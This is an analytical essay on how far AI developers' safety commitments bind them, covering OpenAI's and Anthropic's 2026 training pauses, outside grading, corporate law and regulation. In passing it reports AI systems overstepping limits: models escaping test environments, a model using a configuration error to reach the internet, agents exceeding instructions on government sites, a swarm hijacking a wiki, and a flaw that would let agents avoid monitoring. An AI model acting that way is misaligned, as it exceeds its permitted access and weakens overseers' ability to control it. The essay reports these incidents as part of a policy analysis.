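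#### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to develop a model further only if its risk was "high" or lower once safeguards were in place. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would already have made severe harm more likely, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to prevent that harm.

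Under its own conditions, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk.

Those conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were in 2024, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI may also have to do very little to remain more protective than a careless rival. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 60% and still be more protective. If other developers had the same clause and compared themselves with OpenAI, the least careful company would set the standard for everyone.

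### What the companies gave up in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their work in 2026, although neither stopped building more capable models.

| When | Company | What it held back | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Better security and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment |
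| By 1 September | Anthropic | Some training, and new product features | Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before going back to their old work |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Confidence that it had additional safeguards |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Better security, alignment and misuse safeguards; training may start in January at the earliest |

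#### OpenAI's pauses

The summer pause is the best test so far of whether a written framework affects what a company does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold while it worked out further safeguards.

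OpenAI mostly did what it had promised. From 7 August, when it concluded that Astra might be at the threshold, it monitored every use of the model with tools. If its staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also kept a significant number of Astra jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Jobs that already met the new requirements continued, so "pausing development" did not mean a complete stop.

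OpenAI halted training again in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had also just disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

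During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their closed environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the halt became public. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders did not know that the pause was over.

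The pause may still have been expensive, since even a short halt keeps many chips and researchers from their usual work. But OpenAI has not put a figure on the "real competitive cost", and nobody outside the company can check whether a week was long enough.

#### Anthropic's measures

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training because Claude had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and also gave its pretraining researchers security work.

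Anthropic's November measures went further, and no new incident forced them. The company delayed pretraining mainly to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Lotz reports that it would extend the delay if necessary. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the pause in general releases as a way to let safety and security keep up with development. Anthropic also adopted the 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

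These steps are hard to reconcile with the reason Anthropic gave in February. If pausing alone makes the world less safe, delaying a model alone should too. The best defence is that six weeks is short enough for Anthropic to remain among the leaders. But if so, Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise in February, such as to pause for up to six weeks whenever its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic has paused more since it dropped its promise than it is known to have paused while the promise was in force. This suggests that a company's written commitments are a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic may do more or less than it promised, since nothing obliges it to act the same way next time. Amodei calls the measures "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time". The waiting period is explicitly experimental and most of the other measures are one-off actions, so Anthropic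 could end nearly all of them without breaking its word.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that outsiders can't always see when it had no choice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

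### How outsiders grade the companies

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or lower. No company did better than a D for existential safety, which includes having a credible plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it is not neutral, but the low marks for existential safety match what OpenAI and Anthropic say about unsolved problems in alignment.

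The commitments made at the Seoul summit of May 2024 are a clearer test, because they had a deadline. Each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. Twenty companies eventually signed, but only twelve had published a framework by late 2025.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored those twelve documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every other company's best practices would have scored only 52%. Some of the criteria may suit mature industries better than AI, but few signatories stated how much risk they would tolerate, and it is hard to define an intolerable risk without doing so.

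Those scores measure what companies wrote, which is easier to judge than what they did. For example, Google DeepMind made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety report some weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first version experimental and said it was keeping its promises. The company and its critics agreed on most of the facts, but not on when a model counts as released.

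In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on an earlier set of promises by looking for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. That low figure partly reflects the method, because a company may have good security and sensible reasons not to describe it publicly.

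#### Security failures and late disclosures

The incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence about security. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had escaped from test environments. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters reports that the reviewers had not verified this.

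Several of these failures came from configuration mistakes, not from a company's decision to break a promise. For example, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on some contractor platforms. A sincere commitment to safety gives little protection against an error nobody has noticed, which is a reason to have outsiders check the systems as well as the company's intentions.

Outsiders also need to hear about the failures. Nolan (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI had confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Nine days after Nolan's report, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is an improvement, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI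 decides which cases meet its criteria.

### Revenue, shareholders and the Anthropic trust

Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), up from less than $10 billion in 2025. On 19 November it sold shares to the public for the first time, raising about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

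A six-week delay would cost Anthropic much less than the $7.5 billion it takes in over six weeks at that rate, because it would go on selling its existing models. It would lose only the revenue from customers who leave for a better model elsewhere and the extra that others would have paid for the new one. If a rival took the lead, that loss could grow quickly, and it would also hurt investors who bought shares because they expected rapid growth.

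Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the listing. A company that cared only about its share price would have had little reason to do that. Announcing it before the sale would have been a harder test of Anthropic's priorities, because a lower price would then have cost the company money directly.

#### What a public benefit corporation can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Shareholders would therefore struggle to win a lawsuit over lost profit if the directors held back a model because it was dangerous.

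The law does not require developers to hold a model back. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests against the public's. At a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an AI model cannot use this law to argue that the directors neglected the public. Judges also usually defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith.

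The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be a stronger check. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company designed it in 2023 to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The trustees could therefore replace directors who ignored the mission. They cannot stop a training run themselves, and replacing directors takes time. The 2023 design also lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. By August 2026 the trust had not used even its modest power to request an outside review.

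OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but state officials have more power over it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted its new structure in October 2025 on the condition that its directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can also halt a release, but its members have to be willing to do so even though the company's success funds the nonprofit.

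### Karpf's case against company heads setting the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, thinks the public should stop relying on the good character of these companies' leaders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to assume that Amodei is sincere and is the "less-bad-AI-guy" compared with Altman and Musk. But he thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worry. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay that.

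Karpf also argues that Anthropic could revise any part of Amodei's September plan that became inconvenient, and that everything in the plan would help Anthropic. For example, Amodei wants the government to require the kinds of tests Anthropic already runs, which would burden its competitors more. Karpf would rather have regulators use the powers they already hold. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

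Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators, partly because they lack the legal backing that bank supervisors have and partly because of pay. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside entry-level employees who earn around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who are paid that much by Anthropic or its investors are not independent, but if they earn a fifth as much for similar work, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are assessing. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The day after his essay appeared, Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture, which began as Andersen's consulting arm. Accenture had separated from Andersen before the scandal, so this history is not evidence against it.

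Karpf is right that outside checks without legal force depend on the company's goodwill. His charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself was fairer in September than in November, by which time Amodei had asked for a government agency that could lengthen waiting periods and block training. A company that wanted to avoid outside control would be unlikely to propose that. But nobody knows whether Anthropic would still support these powers if an agency used them to block Anthropic's most profitable model.

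The recruiting problem would remain even under a government regulator, since public salaries are lower still. Banking regulators deal with it partly by restricting which jobs their senior examiners may take after they leave. A law on embedded evaluators could include a similar rule.

### Warnings as marketing or regulatory capture

Some critics suspect that the warnings serve the companies, because a product dangerous enough to threaten humanity must also be very powerful, which may appeal to customers and investors. In June, Anthropic appealed for the option to slow down, days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, outside observers linked the safety warnings to the share sale.

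Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the appeal's co-author, Jack Clark, explained in 2019 why OpenAI considered GPT-2, a model that is trivially weak by today's standards, too dangerous to release. The newsletter treats Clark's worry as sincere, and says he keeps returning to it and then running into "the same competitive wall". Anthropic offered to pause only if its rivals verifiably did so too, which requires nothing of Anthropic until they accept.

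A more specific charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for long queues.

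The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Suppose complying with a safety law costs each developer $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Legislators can largely avoid the problem by exempting small companies. Amodei answered Sacks in 2025 by pointing out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, does this with a $500 million revenue threshold. The threshold could still discourage companies just below it from growing. A rule that limits how capable models may become would also protect the leaders from challengers of any size.

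The timing of the fears also counts against the marketing explanation. Amodei was publishing research on AI accidents in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Researchers with no shares in any developer have given similar warnings. The warnings also work against developers in court, where nonprofits suing to stop AI development quote them. Still, even a sincere warning can be profitable, and a self-interested company can propose a good law. It is therefore more useful to judge a proposal by whether it would reduce the danger than by who suggested it. A waiting period that an agency enforces equally on every large developer does fairly well by that standard, and much better than a federal law that overrides stronger state laws.

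### What would make a promise binding

A promise binds a company if other people can tell when the company breaks it, they can impose serious consequences for breaking it, and the company cannot rewrite the promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Most of the promises described above fail to meet at least two of these three conditions.

#### Law

California's SB 53 gives written frameworks some force by requiring large developers to follow the ones they publish. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or whether they are following their frameworks. But a developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause in late February, almost two months after the law took effect. The maximum fine is $1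 million, which a company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in about every eight minutes.

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, shareholders can also sue it for misleading them about matters that affect the share price. This discourages outright lies, but it is much less effective at making a company keep promises about the future. A company can protect itself by warning investors that its plans may change, and goals it openly calls nonbinding are almost impossible to breach.

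A law that sets the duty itself would be stronger. If Congress required a 60-day wait, Anthropic could not shorten it by revising a policy document.

#### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, which gives the company a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. Amodei wants liability in addition to regulation, and Mowshowitz calls it vital but insufficient.

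Liability is insufficient mainly because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can spend $5 billion on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguard saves society $20 billion on average, far more than it costs. But the developer can lose at most $1 trillion, so the safeguard saves it only $1 billion on average, and it does better financially by taking the risk. Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized accidents but could not cover the worst ones. Anthropic has itself told investors that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. Liability would also be useless after a disaster that left no courts to hear the case.

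#### Verification

Outsiders have to be able to check whether a company is keeping its promises. It is easy to check whether a training run has been delayed, but much harder to check whether safeguards are "sufficient". OpenAI could have made its September pause more credible by having an outside evaluator confirm that training had stopped and test the new safeguards before training resumed.

A company can also give up some of its freedom voluntarily. Anthropic could sign a contract that required approval from its trust or an embedded evaluator before the company restarted a paused run, and that nobody could change without a year's notice. The contract would bind Anthropic almost as tightly as a law would, but it wouldn't bind the company's rivals.

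#### The government's interventions in 2026

The US government has shown that it can overrule a developer within days. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how an executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

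So the government can hold back a dangerous model without a new law from Congress. But in early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not explain how the arrangement worked. Without that information, developers cannot plan around the rules, and the public cannot tell whether the government is acting on safety or political grounds. Trump has shown little interest in using this power to slow the industry. According to Condon, he told reporters after meeting Xi in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

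These interventions also came at the point of release, so they would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began inside OpenAI.
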